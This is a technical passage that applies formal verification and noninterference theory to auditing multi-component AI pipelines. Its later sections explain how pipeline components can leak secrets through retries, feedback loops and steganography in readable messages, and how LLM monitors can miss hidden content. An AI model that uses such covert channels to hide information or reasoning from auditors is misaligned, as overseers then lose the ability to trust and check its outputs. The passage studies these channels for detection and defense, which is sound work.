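The remedy is to record which programs have acted. *Extending the theory of Owicki and Gries with a logic of progress* gives each program a variable that changes from 0 to 1 when the program makes its addition. One program's postcondition becomes "x = 1 and the other hasn't acted, or x = 2 and the other has". When both have finished, both have acted, so x must be 2. Owicki and Gries call these auxiliary variables. They appear only in the proof and don't affect what the program does, and they typically record the program's history or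 how far it has got. The equivalent in a pipeline is to record which component made each change to a shared store, as well as the store's contents.

### How the number of checks grows

According to *Using Hoare logic in a process algebra setting* (2019), the method needs at least 2kk′ + k + k′ checks if one program has k assignments and the other has k′, because no assignment may invalidate any precondition in the other program or that program's final postcondition. This gives four checks for A and B, and seven for the two-step program and the reset.

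With n programs of k assignments each, the number of checks is n(n − 1)k(k + 1), which grows roughly with the square of the number of programs. Four programs with one assignment each need 24 checks, ten need 180, and a hundred need 19,800. *Using Hoare logic in a process algebra setting* predicts that this work will cancel out part of the benefit of using a Hoare logic.

Many of the checks are trivial, because assigning to a variable can't falsify an assertion that doesn't mention that variable. In one of Owicki and Gries's examples, two programs look for the first positive number in a list, one searching the even positions and the other the odd ones. Each records where it finds a positive number, and stops once it reaches the earliest position either has recorded.

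In each proof, the only kind of claim that depends on the other program's record is that the search has reached the earliest recorded position. The other program can only replace its record with an earlier position, so it can't make this claim false. The programs share state safely because each changes it only in ways that keep the other's proof valid.

### Keeping memory separate

A simpler remedy is to ensure that the parts share no state. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, extends Hoare's rules to do this. Its main addition is the separating conjunction P \* Q, which means that memory divides into two non-overlapping regions, one satisfying P and the other Q.

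The frame rule then lets a proof ignore everything that a program doesn't touch:

If {P} S {Q}, then {P \* R} S {Q \* R}.

Here R describes the rest of memory, and S must not change any variable that R mentions. The rule for parallel programs is similar. If {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} S₂ {Q₂} are true, then running S₁ and S₂ in parallel takes P₁ \* P₂ to Q₁ \* Q₂. If A added 1 to x while B added 2 to a separate variable y, their original proofs would combine with no further checks. When both use x, the starting condition has to put the same memory cell in two non-overlapping parts, which is impossible. The rule therefore doesn't apply and can't be used to derive the false conclusion.

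Each program now needs one proof of its own, and the only joint task is to show that the memory divides as required. The bank could likewise give each of its two deciders a separate fund, and each would only have to keep its own fund above zero. But one decider might then have to turn away an applicant while the other's fund still has money in it. Isolated contexts involve a similar trade-off.

Some data must be open to many programs at once. For such data, *A Concurrent Program Logic with a Future and History* (Meyer, Wies and Wolff, 2022) combines separation logic with checks in the style of Owicki and Gries. One of its examples is the Harris set, a linked list that many programs can search and change without locking one another out. To delete an entry, a program first marks it and later removes it from the list.

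A program that has just seen an unmarked entry can't assume that the entry will stay unmarked. Meyer and colleagues therefore replace the claim that the mark is unchanged with the weaker claim that if the entry was marked earlier, it is still marked. This is like weakening x = 1 to "x = 1 or x = 3". Their tool verified the Harris set and several similar structures automatically, once a user had supplied a suitable description of how the structure must always look.

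### Stating what interference is allowed

The other main remedy is to describe the interference instead of preventing it. In rely/guarantee reasoning, which Cliff Jones introduced in the early 1980s, each program comes with a statement of the outside changes it can tolerate and the changes it may cause. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2023), in *Event-based Compositional Reasoning of Information-Flow Security for Concurrent Systems*, write the specification as (p, R, G, q):

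- p is the precondition.
- R, the rely condition, describes the changes that the program's surroundings may make.
- G, the guarantee condition, describes the changes that the program itself may make.
- q is the postcondition.

The rely condition R and the guarantee G each relate the state before a change to the state after it. A program meets its specification if, whenever it starts with p true and all outside changes fit R, each of its own steps fits G and q is true at the end. Two programs can run together if each one's guarantee implies the other's rely condition.

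A's rely condition is that others change x only from 0 to 2 or from 1 to 3, which are exactly the changes B can make. A's guarantee is that it changes x only from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3, and B relies on this. In the list search, each program can rely on the other never replacing its record with a later position.

This condition doesn't depend on how the other program searches. Someone could completely rewrite that program, and the existing proof about its partner would still hold as long as the new version kept the same guarantee. Under Owicki and Gries's method, they would have to repeat the checks against every new assignment. Nobody could finish those checks until all the programs and their proofs existed, which makes the method awkward to use while designing a system.

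But rely/guarantee reasoning doesn't remove the need to record history. *A Framework for Modelling, Verification and Transformation of Concurrent Imperative Programs* (2020) shows that its basic rule for parallel programs also fails when two programs each add 1 to x, unless the proof adds auxiliary variables.

### A garbage collector that is hard to describe in parts

A rely condition is most useful when it doesn't describe the other program's internals. *The Complexity of Interference* (Yatapanage, 2026) studied Mordechai Ben-Ari's 1984 garbage collector, an algorithm for which nobody had found such a condition.

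A garbage collector frees memory that a running program no longer uses. The memory can be modeled as nodes with links between them. A node is in use if the program can reach it by following links from certain nodes called roots. In Ben-Ari's algorithm, the running program, called the Mutator, keeps changing links while the Collector works. The Collector starts with the roots marked. It goes through all the nodes and, at each marked one, marks the nodes that node links to. If the number of marked nodes has risen by the end of the pass, it makes another. Otherwise it frees every unmarked node.

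Without some cooperation from the Mutator, the Collector can free a node that is still in use:

1. The Collector examines node A, which has no links.
2. The Mutator links A to node C.
3. The Mutator removes the link from node B to C.
4. The Collector examines B, which no longer links to anything.
5. The pass ends with no new marks, so the Collector frees C, although A links to it.

Ben-Ari's algorithm avoids this by making the Mutator mark C after step 2, before it changes anything else. The number of marked nodes then rises, so the Collector makes another pass.

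The Collector relies on the Mutator to mark the target of every new link before making its next change. A rely condition can't express this order because it compares only the states at the start and end of a block of outside steps. The Collector may also interrupt the Mutator between making a link and marking its target.

In earlier work, Jones and Yatapanage worked around this with an auxiliary variable that recorded which node the Mutator still had to mark, but this made the Collector's rely condition refer to a detail of how the Mutator works. Temporal logic, which can describe sequences of events, would be another option, but it requires reasoning about whole histories instead of single steps.

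Yatapanage's solution starts from why the Collector needs the marking. At any moment, the Collector has a private set of nodes that it might not visit again. If one of these nodes is marked and links to an unmarked node in use, the Collector might miss the unmarked node. This does no harm if the Collector can still reach the unmarked node by another route, or if the number of marked nodes has risen, because the Collector will then make another pass.

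The Mutator can't see the private set, so its guarantee shouldn't mention it. Yatapanage therefore asks for a proof that the Mutator's steps are harmless for every set of nodes:

For every w: if G(σ, σ′) and p(w, σ), then q(w, σ, σ′).

Here σ and σ′ are the states before and after the Mutator acts, and G is the Mutator's guarantee. p(w, σ) means that the marked nodes in set w link only to marked nodes. q(w, σ, σ′) means that afterwards the Collector can still find any node it needs by another route, or that the number of marked nodes has increased. The guarantee holds for every set w, so it covers the Collector's private set without mentioning that set in the proof about the Mutator.

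Yatapanage gives the main proof by hand, and the computer check of the proofs is unfinished. Some caution is reasonable, because earlier proofs about this algorithm, including Ben-Ari's own, contained mistakes. Klaus Havelund had already verified the algorithm by computer in 1999, using 55 lemmas, but he verified it as a whole. So the algorithm is sound, and the difficulty is in describing each part without exposing the other.

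A bank could have the same problem if one agent deleted notes that no open case referred to while another agent was moving the references. A natural rule for the first agent would be not to delete any note in use, but it could follow that rule only if the second agent's changes never made a note in use look unused.

### Whether splitting saves work

Finding separate proofs can take more work than verifying the whole system at once. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke measured this in *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) for finite-state verification, in which a computer analyses a model with finitely many states. The number of states can grow rapidly with the system's size, so splitting the system ought to help.

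Cobleigh and his co-authors used assume-guarantee reasoning, which resembles rely/guarantee reasoning. It verifies one part of a system under an assumption about the other part, then shows that the other part meets the assumption. An algorithm generated the assumptions. They tried every way of dividing each system in two, used two different verification tools, and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks.

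The split method could handle larger systems than whole-system verification in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The researchers called the results discouraging. Such methods can take a lot of work, partly because an assumption has to capture everything about one part that matters to the other. If the parts interact a great deal, finding the assumption can take more work than verifying the whole system.

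People who know a system well may divide it better. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) verified a protocol that the database company MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent. They wanted to prove that the servers never commit two different entries at the same position in the log.

Their proofs used inductive invariants, which are statements that are true at the start, stay true after every possible step, and imply the property being proved. For a large system, such a statement can become very complicated because it has to stay true after every step that any part can take. Dardik and Kang instead divided the protocol into three components and gave each a contract stating what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

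| Part verified | Proof steps | Clauses in the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Whole protocol | 1,686 | 17 |
| Commits | 61 | 2 |
| Server logs | 123 | 9 |
| Server states and election terms | 188 | 7 |

The three component proofs have 372 steps in total, less than a quarter as many as the proof of the whole system. Much of the reduction probably comes from letting one proof assume facts that another component guarantees. For example, the proof about the logs can assume that each election term has at most one leader, because the component for server states guarantees it.

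However, Dardik and Kang wrote all the conditions linking the components by hand, and the step counts don't include the effort of finding them. An automatic tool found the invariant for the smallest component but failed on the other two and on the whole protocol. The comparison is good evidence that a well-chosen division can shorten a proof, but the study by Cobleigh and his co-authors suggests that an arbitrary one usually won't. Developers of factored pipelines often divide a task to save context or to run steps in parallel, and there is little reason to expect such a division to suit a proof.

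### Do interpretability and alignment carry over from parts to wholes?

Alignment researchers have had a similar argument about AI systems. A property is compositional if the whole has it whenever every part does. One of these researchers, John Wentworth, argues that interpretability and alignment aren't compositional, which would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to make a system safe by splitting it into pieces small enough to oversee.

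Wentworth points out that he understands transistors, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for it, and how to program and train a neural network. He understands every piece and connection, but not what goes on inside the trained network. Likewise, transistors have no goals, but if AI agents are possible, people can build them out of transistors.

He makes a partial exception for groups of aligned agents. If the agents are capable enough to predict what the group will do, each can choose actions that keep the whole group aligned. But factored cognition relies on workers who see only a small part of the problem, so they can't make these predictions. At the extreme, someone could watch a single logic gate in a running program and confirm that it did nothing suspicious. Checking every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop the program from behaving maliciously.

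The logic gates differ from the two programs that add to x, where interference made the proved results false. Every gate does produce the output it should, but correct gates can be combined into almost any program, so checking each gate doesn't show whether the whole program is malicious.

A Hoare-style proof can establish a property of a very large program through small steps, so small pieces aren't in themselves the obstacle. The proof works because someone has found assertions that connect each step to that property. Wentworth is therefore right that checking the pieces is not enough, and the theory supports his view that the central problem is deriving properties of the whole from properties of the parts.

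Ivan Vendrov replied that supporters of factored cognition would agree composition can fail. They believe only that people can choose to combine understandable pieces into an understandable system, as people already do in semiconductor factories, military operations and the Linux kernel, an operating-system core with tens of millions of lines of code. He sees this as more an engineering problem than a research problem. His main worry about factored cognition is that equally powerful systems that nobody understands might be much easier to build.

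Vendrov's examples show that very large systems can have parts that people understand and repair separately. Rely/guarantee reasoning helps explain how this is possible. A programmer can work on one part of a kernel without reading the rest if the other parts interact with it only in agreed ways. But another participant in the discussion objected that our general understanding of such systems doesn't give solid guarantees about them. A working kernel can still contain undiscovered faults.

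People who prove strong properties of a kernel sometimes have to rule out interference first. Zhao and colleagues note that a security proof for seL4, a much smaller kernel, assumed that interrupts were off while kernel code ran, so no other kernel activity could intervene partway through an operation. This approach doesn't work for a kernel whose code runs on several processor cores at once.

Vendrov's argument also depends on good interfaces between the parts. Components of a language-model pipeline usually communicate in ordinary language, which Wentworth considers a leaky and imprecise interface. Kernel developers can restrict a function's input to a number between 0 and 255, but a message in English can contain a fact, an instruction or an argument, and its sender may fail to express what the receiver needs to know.

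A researcher at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, describes a stricter aim for analysing a single neural network: to break a frightening object into pieces that "can't conspire against you". A neuron can't be deceptive on its own, but deception depends on how neurons interact, so checking them one at a time wouldn't rule it out. The pieces must therefore be both simple and independent. Neurons don't qualify because, although each neuron's response to its inputs is simple, it is correlated with other neurons' responses.

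Separation logic provides something close to this, but although separate memory stops programs from affecting each other while they run, it doesn't make their errors independent. Two copies of a model in isolated contexts can still make the same mistake. ARC's requirement also wouldn't keep two deciders within a common budget unless someone had set their separate limits with the total in mind.

### What language models lack

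An auditor judging one finished run can often do without such proofs, because the order of events is already fixed. If A went first, a complete log would record that A changed x from 0 to 1 and B changed it from 1 to 3, and the auditor could check both additions and the final value. The proofs become important for drawing conclusions about other runs, in which B might go first or act at a moment that causes an error.

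To cover other runs, the auditor would need something like a Hoare triple for each component. For a language model, the usual obstacle is that nobody has an exact specification to prove. Unlike "the fund never goes below zero", the requirement "the summary contains everything that matters to the decision" is not exact enough, because people can't list in advance everything that might matter, such as the end date of the teacher's contract.

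The ARC researcher acknowledges a much larger version of this gap. ARC's plan eventually needs a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, are. The researcher writes that ARC has spent very little time on this recently, and that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well.

Even with an exact specification, it would be hard to say which changes a model can tolerate. A proof about the program x := x + 1 can ignore changes to y, because the program's text shows that only x matters, but a language model may respond to anything in its context. The bank could write a rely condition for the decider that lets other components edit shared notes but not the income figures. It still couldn't prove that the decider would follow the lending rule, because an edit to a note might affect the decision.

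Separation is easier to apply to language models than rely/guarantee reasoning because ordinary software can control which files and messages a component can reach, without anyone having to predict what the model will do with them. This limits the ways one component can affect another.

When a property is exact, developers can also enforce it with conventional code instead of relying on the model. Researchers are now adapting contracts to language-model agents, but the lending fund needs only a small conventional program. The deciders could only request payments, and only this program could make them. For each request, it would check that the balance covers the payment and pay in one atomic step, or refuse. The proof that the fund never goes below zero would then not depend on what the deciders write or share.

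## Why secrecy guarantees for parts may not hold for the whole

An auditor can check a rule such as "the fund never goes below zero" on each run of a pipeline separately, but can check a secrecy rule, such as the bank's ban on using nationality, only by comparing runs. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied when secrecy guarantees still hold after components are connected. The guarantees sometimes fail even if each component keeps the secret perfectly when it runs alone.

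### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the standard definition. They model a system as a machine that takes commands from several users and shows each user some output. A group of users G doesn't interfere with a user u if deleting all of G's commands would never change what u sees:

out(u, w) = out(u, w∖G) for every sequence of commands w.

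Here out(u, w) is what u sees after the commands w, and w∖G is w without the commands from G. Goguen and Meseguer call this requirement noninterference. Loosely, it means that secret inputs don't affect what an unauthorised observer sees. At the bank, the secret input is the applicant's nationality, and the observer is anyone who sees the loan decisions.

The definition works only for deterministic systems, which always respond to the same commands in the same way. If a system makes random choices, its output can change even when the secret doesn't. For such systems, researchers turned to conditions about which runs are possible. The best known, generalized noninterference, requires that for any possible run and any change to its secret inputs, there is a possible run that has the new secret inputs and looks the same to the observer.

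### Why no single log can establish secrecy

Suppose a component publishes a random bit on every run, which reveals nothing about a secret bit. A programmer then replaces the random bit with the secret, so the new version reveals the secret every time. Every run of the new version was also a possible run of the old one, because the random bit sometimes equaled the secret. Nobody could therefore tell from a single log from the new version which version produced it.

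McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, used an argument like this to prove that secrecy is a property of the whole set of possible runs, not of individual runs. If it were a property of individual runs, a secure system would stay secure after some of its possible runs were removed. But an observer can be left guessing only if other runs could have looked the same, and removing runs can remove those alternatives.

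More logs can help an auditor check for noninterference. If a deterministic component produces different public outputs in two runs that differ only in the secret, the two logs disprove noninterference. Matching logs don't prove it, because the component may behave differently on untested inputs. If the component makes random choices, a difference between two runs may be due to chance, so the auditor needs enough runs to compare how often each output occurs.

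This also explains why the usual rules for combining proofs don't apply. Frumin, Krebbers and Birkedal (2019) point out in *Compositional Non-Interference for Fine-Grained Concurrent Programs* that functional correctness concerns each run of a program on its own, while noninterference relates several runs. The general theories of composition that computer scientists had developed by the 1990s cover only properties of single runs, so secrecy needed a separate theory.

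### Two outputs that reveal a secret only together

Let h be a secret bit and k a random bit, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the other. Component K publishes k. Component M publishes h XOR k, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The four possible cases are equally likely:

| Secret h | Random k | K publishes | M publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
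| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The information that an output y carries about h is I(h; y) = H(h) − H(h | y), where H(h) is the observer's uncertainty about h in bits and H(h | y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing y. The observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If M publishes 1, h is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the uncertainty is still 1 bit and the output carries 0 bits about h. The same is true of K's output. But only one row of the table matches both outputs, so together they carry the full 1 bit.

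K would pass an audit on its own because it never receives h, and M would pass on its own because it publishes 1 half the time whatever h is. A joint audit would fail the pair because the XOR of their outputs always equals h.

Both auditors calculated correctly, but they treated k differently. M hides h only if the observer doesn't know k, while K's auditor treated k as public. If the auditors had agreed, one component would have failed its audit, M if they classified k as public and K if they classified it as secret. Separate audits can therefore catch this leak, but only if the auditors agree on how to classify everything the components share, including values that look harmless. They also have to know that k is shared, and the components' messages may not show this, for example when two programs generate "random" numbers from the same seed.

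Checking every pair of components isn't enough either. Suppose h is a uniformly random secret bit, k₁ and k₂ are independent random bits, and three components publish k₁, k₂ and h XOR k₁ XOR k₂. Any two of these outputs reveal nothing about h, but all three together determine it. By contrast, the interference checks of Owicki and Gries involve at most two programs at a time.

### McCullough's discovery

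In the XOR example, the components share a random bit. Secrecy can also fail because components exchange messages. Daryl McCullough showed in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) that two systems that each satisfy generalized noninterference can form a system that doesn't.

*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a later report that McCullough co-wrote, gives a simple example for a closely related condition. Under this condition, an observer can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. In the example, two systems, Left and Right, send and receive secret messages. At some point Left publicly announces "stop". Each system then publicly reports whether the number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even.

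Each system is secure on its own. Left can send secret messages at any time, so an odd count might include a message it received or only one it sent. Someone reading the report therefore can't tell whether Left received a message.

When the two systems are connected, each one's secret messages go to the other, but outsiders can still send secret messages to Left. If four messages pass between the systems and none come from outside, both count four and report "even". If one more arrives from outside, Left counts five and Right still counts four. Their reports then differ, so any observer can tell that an outsider sent a secret message.

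Each system was secure because it could change its own count by sending an extra message. Once the systems are connected, an extra message changes both counts, so it no longer hides the difference between the counts.

McCullough's remedy was a stricter condition called restrictiveness. Call two states of a system equivalent if they differ only in secret information. A system is restrictive if it can always accept any input and meets two further requirements:

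- If it receives inputs that differ only in their secret parts, it can go from equivalent states to equivalent states.
- If it can produce some output from one state, then from any equivalent state it can produce output that differs only in its secret parts, and the resulting states are again equivalent.

A secret input therefore can't change anything that might later affect public behaviour. Right breaks this rule, because a secret message just before "stop" changes the report that follows. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proves its main result, that restrictive systems connected together form a restrictive system. The proof works because each state of the combined system is a pair of component states. If each component goes from equivalent states to equivalent states, so does the pair.

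Brackin and colleagues extended restrictiveness to components that communicate by changing shared variables, and proved that properly connecting such components also preserves restrictiveness. So auditors can sometimes reason about secrecy one component at a time even when components share state, but they need to know how each component uses that state.

For example, the order of changes can matter. Frumin and colleagues consider a program that replaces a secret value in a shared record with 0 and then marks the record as public, while another program publishes the value whenever the record is marked public. They proved by computer that this is safe. But if the first program marks the record as public and then replaces the value, the other can publish the secret in between. A bank could make the same mistake if it marked applications as ready to share before removing nationalities from them.

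### Which connections are safe

McCullough's counterexample to generalized noninterference involved several kinds of connection at once, so it didn't show which of them caused the failure. McLean studied three kinds separately: components that run side by side without communicating, components that pass messages one way, and components that form a loop in which the recipient's replies affect the sender. He proved that the first two preserve generalized noninterference, and concluded that feedback was "the culprit" in McCullough's example.

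Generalized noninterference protects secrets by requiring that, for any two possible runs, there is a possible run that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. Connecting components rules out every combination of their runs in which the messages don't match. In a one-way chain, the recipient only has to be able to accept whatever the sender produces. In a loop, the sender's run must also contain exactly the replies that the recipient gives. This can rule out a run that generalized noninterference requires, so the whole system may lack the guarantee even when each component has it.

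Feedback may even create a leak where there was none. In McLean's version of McCullough's example, two components each process secret messages so quickly that an observer never finds one unfinished. Each publicly reports "nothing to cancel" half the time, whatever a malicious program does on the secret side. When the components are connected in a loop, a secret message can pass back and forth between them, so one is always processing it and can't make that report. An observer then never sees both make the report together, whereas without secret messages they would do so 25% of the time. The malicious program can use this difference to send the observer about a sixth of a bit at a time.

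Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composing components without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a method of composition that preserves it even with feedback. In *How and why feedback composition fails* (1996), they proved that feedback between two components is the only kind of connection that can break generalized noninterference, and gave the exact conditions under which a system built from such components remains secure.

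Some secrecy guarantees can fail when parts are combined, even without feedback. Many practical tools, including Jif, JSFlow and SPARK Examiner, enforce a looser condition called progress-insensitive noninterference. It lets a secret determine whether a program goes on producing public output, as long as the outputs never contradict each other. This makes loops in programs much easier to handle. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (2014) that this condition can fail when programs run in parallel under a fair scheduler, which eventually gives every program a turn.

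Their counterexample uses two short programs. One reads a secret number and publishes 0 if the number is even, but nothing if it is odd. This program meets the looser condition, which doesn't treat silence as contradicting an output. The other program always publishes 1. When both run, an even secret can produce 0 followed by 1, while an odd secret can produce only 1. Even the looser condition forbids this difference in the first public output. An unfair scheduler could avoid the contradiction by never running the second program.

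The programs don't exchange any messages, so feedback can't be the cause. A stricter condition, progress-sensitive noninterference, would have rejected the program that reads the secret number, because it counts silence as a difference. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld proved that if two programs each satisfy this condition, their combination does too, whether they run side by side, in a one-way chain or with feedback, even under a fair scheduler. The condition can fail if a single program's output returns to it immediately as input, but not if a buffer holds the output until the program is ready to read it.

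The table shows which guarantees still hold under each type of connection. It combines these results with those of Mantel (2002). *On the Composition of Secure Systems* derives many of the earlier results from a single lemma.

| Condition that every component meets | Side by side | One way | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized noninterference | Survives | Survives | May fail |
| Noninference: deleting all secret events from a possible run leaves a possible run | Survives | Survives | Survives |
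| Separability: any possible secret history can occur with any possible public history | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Restrictiveness | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Progress-insensitive noninterference, fair scheduling | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Progress-sensitive noninterference, fair scheduling | Survives | Survives | Survives |

A security condition isn't necessarily a good one just because it holds however components are connected. McLean considers noninference too weak in general, since secret inputs can still influence public output. Separability is strong, but it doesn't allow public events to affect secret ones, so a system that satisfies it couldn't keep a confidential record of public activity. It therefore matters which version of noninterference a proof establishes. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues found that formally verified systems use different specifications,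 often with small variations that make it harder to tell what the proofs mean for security.

### Retries and replies in agent pipelines

The bank's pipeline is a one-way chain if the reader passes a summary to the checker and the checker passes a note to the decider. It becomes a loop if the decider can send a question back to the checker, or if a reviewer can return a decision with criticism. Adding a retry matters for secrecy because it turns the chain into a loop, even though developers may see it as a minor addition.

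Suppose the decider approves half of all borderline applications at random, and a reviewer who knows the applicant's nationality may request one fresh decision. The decider never learns the nationality, and its decisions are 50/50 whether or not someone asks again, so it passes when audited alone. The reviewer publishes nothing, so it passes too. If the reviewer must choose whether to request a fresh decision before seeing the first one, every applicant still has a 50% chance of approval.

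But if the reviewer sees the decision first, it can send back only the refusals of domestic applicants. Half of domestic applicants are approved on the first try and half of the rest on the second, so 75% are approved, compared with 50% of foreign applicants. The decider still works exactly as it did in its audit. If half the applicants are foreign, each final decision carries only about 0.05 bits of information about nationality, even though the approval rates differ by 25 percentage points.

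An auditor could find this by running the whole pipeline on applications that differ only in nationality. About 60 runs for each nationality would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large. The auditor could also test the decider with a partner that chooses its requests after seeing earlier decisions. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld include such partners in their definitions by letting a program's surroundings adapt to its outputs.

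For a one-way chain, the separate audits would have been enough under certain assumptions. Suppose a component that knows the secret h publishes x and sends a confidential message s to a second component, which then publishes y. The first audit shows that the probability of x doesn't depend on h. The second shows that, given x, the probability of y doesn't depend on s. If each component acts once and their random choices are independent, then

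P(x, y | h) = Σₛ P(x, s | h) P(y | x, s) = P(y | x) Σₛ P(x, s | h) = P(y | x) P(x).

The result doesn't contain h, so the two outputs together reveal nothing about it. This argument fails if the components share randomness, as in the XOR example. It also fails if a retry depends on an earlier answer, because the components then act more than once.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The unfair review process would satisfy generalized noninterference, because approval and refusal are both possible for every applicant. McLean's theorems, like those of Zakinthinos and Lee, concern what is possible, not how likely it is. Zakinthinos and Lee note in *A General Theory of Security Properties* (1997) that even a system satisfying separability can leak information through probabilities. This matters especially for language models, because a model that samples its words at random can produce almost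 any output. Showing that an output was possible with a different secret therefore provides very little evidence that the output doesn't leak the real one.

The theorems also assume that every component meets its condition for all inputs. An auditor of a language model usually tests only a sample of inputs, and loops make that sample less representative because each reply becomes part of an input that may be untested. The theorems also assume that people can label each event as secret or public, but a paragraph of English may contain both kinds of information.

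Noninterference can also forbid too much. A loan decision has to depend on the applicant's income, even though income is confidential, so the bank needs a rule specifically about nationality. Even then, income may provide clues to nationality. Changing only the nationality on an application tests whether the pipeline uses nationality directly, but not whether it uses other details as a substitute.

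One result carries over more easily because it doesn't depend on how a component works. Brackin and colleagues showed that an untrusted component can't break the security of a restrictive system if the component receives only information it is cleared to see and sends its output only to recipients with at least the same clearance. Mantel likewise found that components need little or no checking if they handle no confidential events or produce nothing the observer can see. The bank could therefore use a decider whose reasoning nobody understands, as long as nothing derived from nationality can reach it. A reviewer who has seen the nationality then couldn't send anything back to the decider, not even a request to try again.

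## Hidden information in messages that auditors can read

If the reader sees the whole application, the bank can't easily keep everything derived from nationality away from the decider, because the decider works from the reader's summary. An auditor can compare every word of that summary with the application, but one application has many accurate summaries, and the reader's choice among them could depend on nationality. If 1,024 summaries would pass the auditor's check and the decider can tell them apart, the reader's choice of one can convey up to 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

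Steganography means hiding information inside a message that looks ordinary. Even a complete log doesn't rule it out, because the recipient may be able to learn things from a message that an auditor reading the same text can't detect.

### Lampson's bill

The problem is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service program owned by someone else. He used the term "confinement problem" for the problem of letting the program do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. He pointed out that a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a badly done job, which produces wrong results.

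Some leaks go through storage, such as a file that the program's owner can read later. A system can block these fairly easily once somebody has found every kind of storage. The bill is harder to deal with because the owner has to receive a copy, and the program can encode data in the exact amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's form could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that stopping it completely would take more far-reaching measures.

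He classed the bill as a legitimate channel because its purpose is to carry information. He reserved the term "covert channel" for routes that nobody intended to carry information, such as a program's effect on the computer's speed. The messages in a factored pipeline are legitimate channels, so a rule against unapproved communication doesn't affect them.

Lampson's full solution, which he called masking, was to let the customer determine what goes into the channel. The customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the service can accept or reject the job. The bank could do this with the applicant's surplus, which a small conventional program can calculate, but not with the summary, because working out what the summary should contain is the reader's task.

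Lampson also offered a cheaper alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit how many bits can leak.

### Comparing a message with ordinary text

The cryptographer Christian Cachin defined how well a message is hidden by comparing two probability distributions. P_C gives the probability of each ordinary text, and P_S gives the probability of each text that carries a hidden message. The relative entropy between them is

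D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σₓ P_C(x) log [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

where the sum covers all possible texts x. A method of hiding messages is ε-secure if this number is at most ε. It is perfectly secure if the number is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, put the distributions in the opposite order, but zero means the same either way.

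Suppose an auditor must decide whether a text is ordinary or carries a hidden message, and the two are equally likely. If the relative entropy between the two kinds of text is ε, measured with natural logarithms, no test can be right with probability greater than ½ + ½√(ε/2), which is 55% when ε is 0.02. Relative entropy adds up over independent texts, so the limit rises to 85% for a batch of 50 texts that are either all ordinary or all message-carrying. If ε is zero, the auditor can only guess, however many texts there are.

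This definition requires knowing what ordinary text looks like, and nobody knows that for language models. Anwar and colleagues point out that the problem is circular, because to collect examples of reasoning without hidden information, researchers would first need to know which examples contain it. Normal reasoning also differs between models and training methods, so examples collected from one model may not be a suitable reference for another.

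Researchers often ask another model whether a text looks suspicious or illegible. This check can miss hidden content that looks normal, or flag strange wording that is a harmless result of training. OpenAI's o3, for example, has produced reasoning with odd word choices that may or may not mean anything.

### Measuring who benefits from a message

Anwar and colleagues measure how much a message helps its recipient compared with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any code the sender and recipient may share. The auditor gives both the same task, once with the message and once without. If the message helps the recipient more than it helps the sentinel, it contains something that the sentinel can't use.

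Let Y be the correct answer to the task, X the information that both models have anyway, and Z the message. The utility u(Y, c) is the value of answering c when the correct answer is Y. For example, it can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. V is the set of decision methods available to a model, and each method d turns information into an answer. The best expected utility without and with the message is:

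U_V(Y | X) = sup over d in V of E[u(Y, d(X))]

U_V(Y | X, Z) = sup over d in V of E[u(Y, d(X, Z))]

Here sup means the highest value that the methods in V can reach or approach. The usable information in the message is the improvement it makes possible:

I_V(Z) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

The amount of usable information in a message depends on who reads it, unlike a count of bits. For example, a letter in French contains no usable information for someone who reads only English.

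The steganographic gap is the recipient's usable information minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I_rec(Z) − I_sen(Z)

The normalised gap is the gap divided by the recipient's usable information, or 1 − I_sen/I_rec. It is at most 1 if the message helps the recipient and doesn't hurt the sentinel.

Suppose half the bank's applicants are foreign, and the auditor has both models predict which ones. Without the summaries, both are right 50% of the time. With them, the decider is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%, gains of 40 and 10 points. Dividing the 30-point gap between these gains by the decider's 40 gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so the sentinel can't access three quarters of the information the decider can use.

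Anwar and colleagues show that their measure includes the older kind of definition as a special case. Suppose the task is to say whether a text carries a hidden message, the recipient always knows, and the sentinel can use any statistical test. The normalised gap is then 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of texts with and without a hidden message. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A perfectly hidden message therefore has the largest possible gap, even though no test of the text could reveal it.

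### Tests with known codes

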